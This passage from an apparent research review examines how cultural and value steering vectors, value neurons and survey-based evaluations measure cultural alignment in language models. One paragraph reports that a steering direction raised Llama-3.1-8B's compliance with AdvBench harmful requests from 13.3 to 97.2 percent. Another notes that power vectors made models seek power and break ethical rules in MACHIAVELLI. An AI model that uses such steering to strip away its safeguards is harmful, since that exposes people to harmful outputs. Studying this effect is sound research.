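The researchers built one steering vector for each axis from contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair contain the same training dilemma, each followed by a different option, and neither mentions a country. The researchers added the vectors at four layers, roughly a third to halfway up, in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B.

The method uses information about the country in two other ways. The first is a prompt with a profile, such as "You are Aarav, a person from India", followed by statements about things like how important God is to him and how he views abortion. The second is the steering strength α. For each country, the researchers chose the value that brought the model closest to that country's real coordinates on held-out training dilemmas. The table gives the model's distance from each country's position on the map with no intervention,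 with the profile alone, and with both the profile and the vector.

| Country | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.14 → 1.19 → 1.63 | 1.71 → 1.68 → 1.30 | 2.08 → 2.03 → 0.48 |
| India | 3.66 → 2.55 → 0.75 | 2.45 → 2.20 → 1.86 | 3.59 → 2.40 → 0.63 |
| Mexico | 3.90 → 3.02 → 1.60 | 2.65 → 2.76 → 2.05 | 3.81 → 3.48 → 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 3.05 → 1.18 → 1.67 | 1.80 → 1.53 → 1.14 | 2.97 → 2.87 → 0.30 |

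Adding the vector to the profile clearly helps in Qwen, which ends up close to all four countries. Llama moves much less. In Gemma, adding the vector gives worse results for Denmark and Vietnam than using the profile alone.

These distances don't show that the models contain a Vietnamese or Mexican set of values, because each profile lists the country's average answers to the questions that define the target, and the researchers also fitted α to that target. The profiles also seem to contain a coding error. They describe the typical Mexican as "not at all happy" and the typical Dane as "not very happy", but people in both countries usually report high happiness in surveys.

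The direction of movement is also puzzling, because a positive α in the formula should push the model towards self-expression. When Dang and colleagues tested the vector for that axis at α = 0.2, Llama moved towards survival in all three settings, by 0.17 to 0.26 units. Qwen moved towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas and towards survival in legal ones, and its overall change was almost zero. Either these vectors had the opposite sign to the one in the formula, or adding them does something other than make the model favour the options they were derived from.

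Steering with both the profile and the vector also lowered accuracy on 1,000 exam questions from Global MMLU, from 60.8 to 53.6 percent in Gemma, from 73.4 to 70.0 in Qwen and from 58.5 to 57.5 in Llama. The profile alone lowered Gemma's accuracy to 56.2 percent, so the vector accounts for less than half of Gemma's drop.

Value vectors can do much more damage than this. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) steered the older Llama-2-7b-chat towards the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, such as security, tradition and benevolence. The model's average score on four MMLU exam subjects dropped from 47.6 to 27.2 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The score recovered to 45.5 percent when they added a separate classifier that switches steering off for questions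 unrelated to values. The classifier only keeps the vector away from those questions, so the vector itself is no more specific to values than before.

### Movement on the other axis

Ideally, a vector for one axis would leave the other unchanged. Dang and colleagues measure how far this fails with an entanglement ratio:

E = size of the movement on the other axis ÷ size of the movement on the intended axis

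With vectors alone, E was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. For every unit of intended movement, the models also moved 0.7 to 0.8 units on the other axis. Adding the profile lowered E to 0.53 in Llama, but only to 0.73 in Gemma and 0.74 in Qwen. In the most extreme case, the vector for survival and self-expression moved Gemma 2.3 units towards traditional values on legal dilemmas.

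Dang and colleagues suggest that this reflects a real connection, because the two axes are also correlated across countries in the survey (r = 0.474). Their ratio, E, can't establish this because it ignores the direction of the unintended movement, while a positive correlation means that the two coordinates tend to rise together. Vectors that moved the model in random directions on the map would have a median E of 1, so values of 0.7 to 0.8 aren't far from what chance would produce. The study reports no random vectors for comparison. Some of the overlap may also come from the scoring, because a single answer can contribute to both coordinates.

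The relationships between values inside a model also don't always match those among people. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Jin and colleagues found similar directions for security and self-direction, which Schwartz's theory treats as conflicting values.

Overlapping vectors can still allow separate control in principle. Suppose one vector moves the model by (1, 0.8) and the other by (0.8, 1). Adding 2.78 times the first and subtracting 2.22 times the second gives (1, 0), which is movement along only one axis. This works if the effects add linearly, but it takes almost three times the strength. In these experiments, the models hardly moved further once α passed 0.5 or 0.6, so the combination might never isolate one axis.

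### In what sense the vector is cultural

A vector built from dilemmas about religious holidays and obedient children captures a contrast between values. It contains no information about Vietnam, so researchers could also use it to imitate a religious Dane. Two countries at the same point on the map would need the same shift, however much they differed in family life or etiquette. The word "cultural" comes from the map, which shows that national averages differ on these questions.

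There is still a case for calling such a vector cultural, because values are part of most definitions of culture, including the one Veselovsky and colleagues use. The vector can also change a model's choice without adding any local nouns, which the country vectors in the earlier steering experiments rarely had to do.

One way to decide would be to steer a model to Vietnam's position and ask it survey questions outside the ten, such as dilemmas about caring for elderly parents or about immigration. If its answers moved closer to Vietnamese averages than to those of other countries at a similar position, the vector would be activating something the model associates with Vietnam. If they moved equally close to the averages of all these countries, "value vector" would be the more accurate name. The test would have to leave out the profile, because it names the country.

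### Values a model shows and values a prompt requests

Many experiments instruct the model to adopt a cultural perspective. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model internally represents a value the same way when asked to express it as when it does so unprompted.

Han, Lim and colleagues took 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots and had models answer them both without any instruction about values and with an instruction such as "You value Stimulation", which included a definition. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Within each condition, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of each answer and built a steering vector from the difference between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't. They call the vector from the uninstructed answers intrinsic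 and the one from the instructed answers prompted. For the same value, the two vectors point in partly similar directions. To find out what is unique to each, the researchers removed the part of each vector that lies along the other and steered with the remainder. The table shows how much each version raised the target value's score in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten values and five languages.

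| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Both vectors work, and vectors from English text also work when the questions are in Chinese, Spanish, French or Korean. There is some evidence that the vectors change the model's choices as well as its self-descriptions. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, the vectors for power made the model seek power and break ethical rules more often, while those for benevolence made it do both less often.

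The prompted vector's remainder steers questionnaire answers far better than the intrinsic vector's remainder, but free answers hardly better. It also makes the writing more repetitive. Only 20 percent of the word pairs in its answers to a set of dilemmas were distinct, compared with 40 percent for the intrinsic remainder. Answers steered towards achievement with the prompted remainder often used "achieve", "excellence" and "goal", while those steered with the intrinsic remainder used more ordinary words such as "provide" and "consider".

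To see what else the prompted vectors contain, the researchers subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted one. The ten differences had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.476, so much of what prompting adds is the same whichever value the prompt names. They then added the average difference to models given harmful requests and system prompts that encouraged compliance. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 13.3 to 97.2 percent. Adding the same direction also made a model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation. Han, Lim and colleagues conclude that the direction strengthens compliance with instructions in general.

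The way they built the vectors may explain this. In the instructed condition, answers that express the value also follow the instruction, while the others don't. The difference between the two groups therefore reflects instruction-following as well as the value.

The same thing could happen with prompts such as "Answer as someone from Turkey". Suppose the first component of an activation tracks Turkey, the second tracks Norway and the third tracks following instructions. A vector that compares answers with and without the Turkish instruction might be (3, 0, 2), and the Norwegian one (0, 3, 2). Adding either vector would make the model follow instructions more, as well as shift its answers toward that country. The two vectors would also have a cosine of 0.31, although their country components do not overlap. Subtracting the Norwegian vector from the Turkish one gives (3, −3, 0), which removes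 the instruction-following component but also pushes the model away from Norway.

Instruction-following can enter a steering vector even when both sides of a contrast pair get the same instruction. Dang and colleagues also built vectors with the country profile in front of both options. If the profile describes a devout person, one option follows it and the other contradicts it. A sentence such as "I live in Turkey", which Veselovsky and colleagues used, seems less prone to this problem because it states a fact instead of giving an order. Han, Lim and colleagues tested values, not nationalities, so it remains unclear how much instruction-following contributes to country vectors. Researchers could measure this by adding a Turkish vector while the model follows an unrelated instruction, such as one about grammatical gender.

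Leaving out the instruction creates a different risk, because the vector can pick up the texts' topics along with the value. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts that do and don't express security, the two groups shared only 3 of their 25 most frequent words. The words only on the first group's list included "online", "digital" and "financial", so a vector from these texts would partly represent internet safety and money. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each text so that people in the same scenario acted on the opposite value. This raised the number of shared words to 17, and vectors from these pairs steered the model more successfully.

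### Neurons for national and basic values

Two teams have searched for values in single neurons, as others did for cultural knowledge. Hu and colleagues chose 12 Chinese social values, including patriotism, harmony, dedication and the rule of law. The list matches the core socialist values that the Chinese government promotes, so it describes an official ideal, which may not be what people in China value most.

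Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write 72,000 examples in Chinese and English for finding neurons tied to specific values, and 2,400 for testing. Each example presents a dilemma with one choice that upholds a value and one that violates it. The examples for finding neurons also include an explanation of why upholding the value is right. Hu and colleagues selected neurons that are active mostly for one value, using the same kind of entropy score as Namazifard and Galke, and set them to zero in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Then they asked each model to rate its support for each choice as a percentage.

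In many cases, though not all, switching off the neurons for a value reduced support for that value more than for the others. The effect was stronger when the researchers had used Chinese text to find the neurons. The study did not test random neurons for comparison, so some of the drop could be due to general damage to the model. The neurons may also respond to topics rather than values. Each value is represented by only two kinds of conflict, such as personal interests against social responsibilities for dedication, and the test stories use the same conflicts. A neuron that responds to stories about overtime would therefore look like a dedication neuron. The researchers set out to get beyond the values a model states, but the percentage of support they measured is also something the model states.

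Su and colleagues worked with the four broad groups into which Schwartz sorts his values: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. They told a model to immerse itself in a description of a value, or of its opposite, and then to answer an everyday question. For each neuron they calculated

δ = share of prompts with the value on which it is active − share with the opposite value

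and selected neurons where δ was at least 3 percentage points in either direction. Switching off all of these neurons would weaken both sides, so the researchers strengthened one side and suppressed the other. A neuron with activation m on the desired side gets the new activation m × (1 + γδ), where γ sets the strength. If a neuron is active on 60 percent of prompts about conservation and 50 percent of prompts about its opposite, δ is 0.10, and γ = 2 raises its activation by 20 percent. Neurons on the other side can no longer have an activation above zero.

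In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4 percent of the neurons passed the threshold, and most of those were around layer 15 of 32. A language model rated the edited model's answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the value. For conservation, the answers scored 4.15, compared with 3.85 using the best of three other ways of selecting neurons. Editing more of the selected neurons raised the scores further, while editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference.

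This is better causal evidence than that of Hu and colleagues, who write that they have only begun to explore whether the neurons they identified have a causal effect. But the judge scores how strongly a value is present in the text, so an answer that talks at length about respecting family traditions could score highly for conservation even if it ended by recommending against it. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test factual accuracy or reasoning after editing, and their largest model has nine billion parameters.

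An experiment on advice could avoid the problem with the judge. Researchers could ask an edited model to divide a family's savings between a grandmother's care and a son's new business, and record only the amounts, so that vocabulary about tradition would not affect the score.

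## How much of the result comes from the questions, the scoring and the labels

An editing experiment could appear to give a different result if it recorded an amount of money instead of a judge's rating, even with the same model and the same edited neurons. Every study in this field depends on choices like this. A probe needs labels, such as the country that a statement describes, and an intervention needs a score to measure its effect. Several studies show how much these choices matter by varying the questions or the scoring while keeping the model fixed.

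### Small changes to a survey question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of language models on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The first, stability, is that a model's cultural preferences stay the same when the format changes. The second, extrapolability, is that agreement with a country on a few issues predicts agreement on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can make a model answer as people in a given country would.

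To test whether models' answers were stable, researchers used 180 international survey questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, asked models for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 with all answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

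They also tested stability without asking about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in culturally contrasting versions, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the candidates. The test used 100 pairs for each of the six cultural dimensions in the psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

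Some of these changes are substantive, since a career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter. People's answers also depend on the order of options and the length of the scale. Khan and colleagues compare the models' format effects with differences between countries, not with format effects in people, so their results don't show that models are less stable than people. They do show that one format isn't enough to establish what a model prefers.

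To test extrapolability, the researchers had models answer a 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries, with each model covering 13 of them. They grouped the countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions and checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. The human data showed the same pattern, so this is a property of the dimensions as much as of the models. It still matters for steering, because a vector that moves a model's answers about religion towards Mexico's may not change its answers about hierarchy at work.

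To test steerability, the researchers prompted the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, even with the optimised prompt, the models' answers were further from a population's answers, on average, than those of another country.

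The comparison may slightly favour people if each country's answer is an average. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a four-point question, 0.10 apart. The option closest to 0.45 is 0.33, which is 0.12 away, so even the best single answer is further from the first country than the second country is. This is unlikely to explain a ratio of 6.14. The drop to 1.94 shows how much the measured distance depends on the prompt.

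In the clearest example, the result depended on whether the model could give a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality, based on questions that forced it to choose between two countries. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a four-point scale, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time.

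The ranking may still be meaningful, because a forced choice can reveal a slight preference that a neutral option hides, and developers may have trained the model to give the neutral answer. But this finding affects how to interpret two of the steering experiments. Veselovsky and colleagues mostly offered one local and one American option, and Dang and colleagues read only the probabilities of A and B. In either design, a vector that turns a near-tie into a narrow preference can look effective, although the model might have chosen "no preference" with and without steering if that option had been available.

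The result also depends on how agreement is measured. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared model and human answers to the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries. Two common measures of the distance between those answers correlated only weakly, so the closest model by one measure may not be the closest by the other. A model can also match the average answer to each question without reproducing the correlations between answers. For example, it might match a country's average religiosity and average view of abortion but miss that religious respondents are more likely to oppose abortion.

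### Prompt tone and positions on the map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how precisely researchers can place a model on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They gave 12 models the ten survey questions behind the map and separated three sources of variation. To measure sampling noise, they asked each question ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which of the likely words a model picks. To measure the effect of wording, they used 30 versions of the instructions, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". The third source is the difference between models. For each model and question, they calculated

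noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across prompts) ÷ spread across models

where each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. This happened in 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question, or 42 percent, and the highest ratio was 5.56. Larger models weren't always more reliable. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so on only two.

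The threshold somewhat overstates the noise because it adds the spread across seeds to the spread across prompts. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.2, and the spread across models is 0.4. The ratio of noise to model spread is then 1.25. If the seed and prompt effects are independent, their combined spread is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, and the ratio falls to 0.90. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the spreads gives an upper bound on the noise, so some of the 49 cases might pass with the square-root formula.

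The "signal" is also the variation between models, not between human cultures. A noise-to-signal ratio above 1 can therefore mean either that a model's answers are erratic or that all the models give similar answers. If national averages for the same question had a standard deviation of 1.5, noise of 0.5 would be small enough to tell many countries apart.

The shifts on the map don't depend on this ratio. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. On average, both friendly and combative tones moved models towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The combative tone raised the secular-rational coordinate by 0.51.

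Some movements in steering studies are smaller than the largest tone effect. When Dang and colleagues added value vectors to a country profile, Llama moved only 0.34 to 0.71 units closer to the four target countries. Qwen moved 1.55 to 2.89 units closer, exceeding the largest tone effect only for Mexico and Vietnam. The comparison is rough because the two studies scale their maps differently and test different models.

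Tone also adds less noise to a steering experiment than one would expect from these numbers. Researchers usually compare a model with and without the vector under the same prompt, so the effect of tone cancels out if it shifts both results equally. Dang and colleagues also average over many dilemmas and randomly assign the two values to A or B, so a preference for one letter has little effect. Tone matters more for the claim that a steered model has reached Denmark's position, because a friendlier prompt might move it away again. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment in all three tones with the same vector and strength.

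Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place two models on the map because the models refused some of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, refused the question on national pride. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change the result. When they asked about "the role of God" for this reason, it was the least reliable of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. With the survey's own wording, the median was 0.95. Reading the probabilities of A and B avoids refusals, but it ignores that the model might have refused to answer.

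### Where a country is, and where it was

Surveys of models can work better when the questions are about a population instead of the model itself. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, what share of people in a country would choose each answer. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. On a map where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre, the models placed 40 countries an average of 0.153 to 0.238 units from their latest surveyed positions. When the question didn't name a country, the distance was 0.49 to 0.62 units. These units are much smaller than those in the tone experiment, so these distances can't be compared with the 2.41 units above.

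The models did worse when the researchers added a year and compared the models' answers with surveys going back to about 1999. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only 45 to 68 percent of the typical movement. Six other countries, including Japan and India, had reversed direction. The models reproduced both the reversal and a substantial part of the movement in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model.

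Daryani and colleagues also report that the models' present-day answers lag 4.5 to 7 years behind the latest survey. They measure the lag by finding the survey round closest to a model's answer. Because there is no later round to match, random errors can only make a model look out of date. Picking a round at random would give an average lag of 1.1 to 1.2 rounds, since most countries have three rounds and the others have four. The models' lags were 0.67 to 0.97 rounds, so some of the lag may be ordinary inaccuracy. The models also respond only weakly when a question names a year, which is better evidence that they track change poorly.

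The lack of dates affects steering vectors too. A vector for "Japan" built from undated sentences mixes the model's associations with Japan from different periods. If researchers score it against a 2019 survey, some of the remaining error may come from differences between decades.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Arif and colleagues tested the same CultureLens scenarios in two formats. The tested models either chose between the documented behaviour and its opposite, or wrote advice freely, which two language models then judged for whether it matched the documented norm. With the country named, the tested models chose the documented behaviour in 75.6 to 87.3 percent of cases, but only 58.2 to 74.5 percent of their free answers matched the norm. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how models behave in open-ended use.

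Guessing could account for much of this gap. A model that correctly identifies the norm in half of the scenarios and guesses in the rest gets 75 percent right, because half of its guesses succeed. Doubling the score and subtracting 100 corrects for this. The table shows the corrected scores beside the published percentages. The last three rows come from the 3,495 scenarios in which the prompt stated a relevant value, such as avoiding offence, but no country.

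| Information in the prompt | Model | Two options | Corrected for guessing | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| Country | Gemma-3-12B | 83.7 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| Country | Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| Value | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Value | Gemma-3-12B | 94.1 | 88.2 | 60.8 |
| Value | Qwen-3.5-27B | 93.4 | 86.8 | 75.1 |

When the country is named, the multiple-choice scores corrected for guessing are close to the free-answer scores, so the difference between choosing an answer and writing one may be much smaller than the difference in the raw percentages. The correction assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge picks each of the two options equally often, which may be wrong if its American default favours one of them.

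When the prompt states a value, a large gap remains for Gemma and Qwen, probably because the options help. If a prompt says that avoiding offence is important, a model can easily match that to the option of pointing out errors indirectly rather than directly. When it writes its own advice, it has to generate the indirect approach itself. A steering vector that makes a model more considerate in general could therefore raise multiple-choice scores without adding any knowledge of a country.

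The way a prompt presents a norm also has a large effect. On a smaller test set, Qwen resisted false norms in the prompt 48 percent of the time. With the norms' wording unchanged, resistance fell to 5 percent when the prompt attributed them to a guide to local customs and rose to 86 percent when it attributed them to hearsay. The same model could therefore appear gullible or robust, depending on which version a study used.

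Low scores in this test don't necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge, because a false norm in the prompt can override a correct answer. Arif and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops later tokens from receiving information from chosen earlier ones. They looked at scenarios that a model answered correctly when the prompt gave only the country. With a false norm added, Llama still resisted in only 25.5 percent of them and Gemma in 17.6 percent. Blocking attention to the false norm in every layer raised resistance to 88.9 percent for Llama and 85.7 percent for Gemma. Blocking it in only a few middle layers raised resistance to 66.0 and 73.2 percent. Across the whole test set, blocking an equally long part of the situation instead did not increase resistance.

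### Countries as cultures

Most of the probes and vectors in earlier sections use countries as labels. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) tested how well country labels work for values by combining 558 studies that used Hofstede's model. About 80 percent of the variation in values was within countries.

Suppose that values follow a bell curve in every country and that two countries' averages differ by one standard deviation of the national averages. A random person from the higher-scoring country then scores above a random person from the lower-scoring one only about 64 percent of the time. The true figure could be somewhat different because each data point in the meta-analysis is a sample of people, not an individual, so differences in how and when researchers ran their studies may count as variation within a country.

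Taras and colleagues suggest that, for values, it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries. They note that country may be the best available label for customs, language and artefacts. Country labels are therefore easier to defend for BLEnD's questions about snacks and sports than for dilemmas about obedience.

National averages also carry information. According to Johnson, the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map explain about 71 percent of the variation between societies, and countries' positions correlate above 0.9 from one survey wave to the next. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that independent studies have found similar structures. Greco and colleagues' lower figure of 39 percent is for variation in individual answers to the ten questions. Averaging removes most individual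 differences, so the map can describe countries well but individuals poorly. A vector that moves a model to Vietnam's average would be a poor guide to what one Vietnamese user wants.

### Who decides what is typical

Annotators rated CultureLens's scenarios highly, which shows that the scenarios reflect the Cultural Atlas, their only source, but not that the Atlas is accurate. If the Atlas were wrong about how Indonesians receive gifts, a scenario based on it could still get full marks, and a model that answered correctly would lose points. NormAd also relies on the Atlas, so agreement between the two benchmarks doesn't independently confirm the norms.

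DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the scenarios and both answer options, and the wording of the options may give away the documented one. When no country was named, Gemma chose the documented option in 77.8 percent of cases. Correcting for guessing lowers this to 55.6 percent, which is still higher than the 40.4 percent of its free answers that matched. The other two models showed no such excess, so this may be specific to Gemma.

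For the free answers, Arif and colleagues compared their two judges with human annotators on 105 labels. The judges agreed with people on 85.7 and 86.7 percent of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts such figures for the agreement expected by chance. For the first judge, chance agreement would be about 49 percent, so

kappa = (0.857 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) = 0.72

which is usually considered good agreement. The judges agreed with each other more often, on 94.4 percent of all answers, with a kappa of 0.88. They may share errors that people don't make, and averaging their scores wouldn't remove those errors. When a judge did label an answer as matching, people agreed 96 percent of the time, so the reported scores are probably a little too low.

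These judges were given the documented norm, which makes the task fairly simple. Deciding whether a story is faithful to Egyptian culture is much harder, so we can't assume the same agreement rate for the judges in Khanuja and colleagues' steering experiments.

One person from India, one from Vietnam and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the dilemmas that Dang and colleagues used. A majority approved 296 of the 300 test dilemmas. One person and the model could approve a dilemma even if the other person disagreed.

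### Matching the majority

Even accurate labels can reward the wrong behaviour if they record only the most common answer. Suppose 60 percent of people in a country answer yes to a question and 40 percent answer no. A model that always answers yes matches a random respondent 60 percent of the time, while one that answers yes at random 60 percent of the time matches only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although it better reproduces the population's split in answers.

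In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured alignment and diversity when they fine-tuned six models on answers from the World Values Survey. The models answered 31 questions as personas from 14 countries, with details such as age, sex and education. Alignment measures how closely each answer matches the corresponding person's answer. Diversity measures how much answers differ between personas from different countries. The table shows the lowest and highest values among the six models.

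| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5–31.2 | 3.9–10.0 | 37.9 |
| Share of answers matching the most common human choice | 38.5–41.6% | 47.6–57.7% | 50.0% |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but sharply reduced diversity. It didn't always lead models to the majority answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "do not trust very much". The trade-off between alignment and diversity appears when each model is compared before and after fine-tuning, but across models, higher alignment wasn't significantly associated with lower diversity.

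The human figure of 37.9 reflects more than cultural difference, because it compares individuals, and two people from the same country can also disagree. A score of 3.9 is still far too low. Reading the probabilities of all the options would show whether the models have lost the minority answers or rank them second.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for an internal explanation. For each question, they recorded the 100 most active MLP neurons in every layer, and they combined these across questions. In most cases, the fine-tuned model reused less than 10 percent of the neurons in the original model's set. In most models, there were less than half as many newly active neurons as neurons in that original set. They suggest that fine-tuning confines cultural information to a small, mostly separate part of the activation space, which leaves less room for differences.

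They acknowledge that this isn't a rigorous causal test. A count of highly active neurons is only a rough measure of how many directions a model uses, since a few neurons can combine in many ways. Fine-tuning on unrelated multiple-choice questions might also change which neurons are most active. Comparing the two kinds of fine-tuning would show whether the effect has anything to do with culture.

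These results concern fine-tuning and don't necessarily apply to steering. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments, steering left answers more varied than naming the country did. But a study that chooses its steering strength by how often the model's answers match the majority answer creates a similar incentive.

### When imperfect labels are good enough

Flawed labels can still support a comparison between two conditions if the errors affect both in the same way. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of four-option questions correctly after researchers mask random neurons, and 40 percent after they mask culture neurons. If one label in five is wrong, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other options, the measured scores are about 51 and 36 percent. The difference shrinks from 20 points to about 15.

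Several of the earlier results are more credible because they compare interventions using the same questions or scoring. Yamamoto and colleagues tested culture neurons and random neurons on the same BLEnD questions, so errors in BLEnD can't easily explain why only the culture neurons mattered. When they masked the neurons for one country at a time, each country's questions had the same flaws in every run. Said and Shock likewise scored their country vectors and random vectors with the same lists of local terms.

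Flaws shared by two results matter less only when comparing those results. A claim that a model is closer to Denmark than to Germany, or gets 60 percent of a country's customs right, depends on the quality of the labels. Beating a control also doesn't establish what a label means, because a probe for "Nigeria" can outperform one trained on shuffled labels just by detecting topics.

The defence fails when an error favours one condition. If a judge gives too much credit for hieroglyphs, it will overrate Khanuja and colleagues' steered story about Horus but not the prompted one, because the steering added the hieroglyphs. Researchers could check for this by asking people in Egypt to compare the stories without telling them which setup produced each one.
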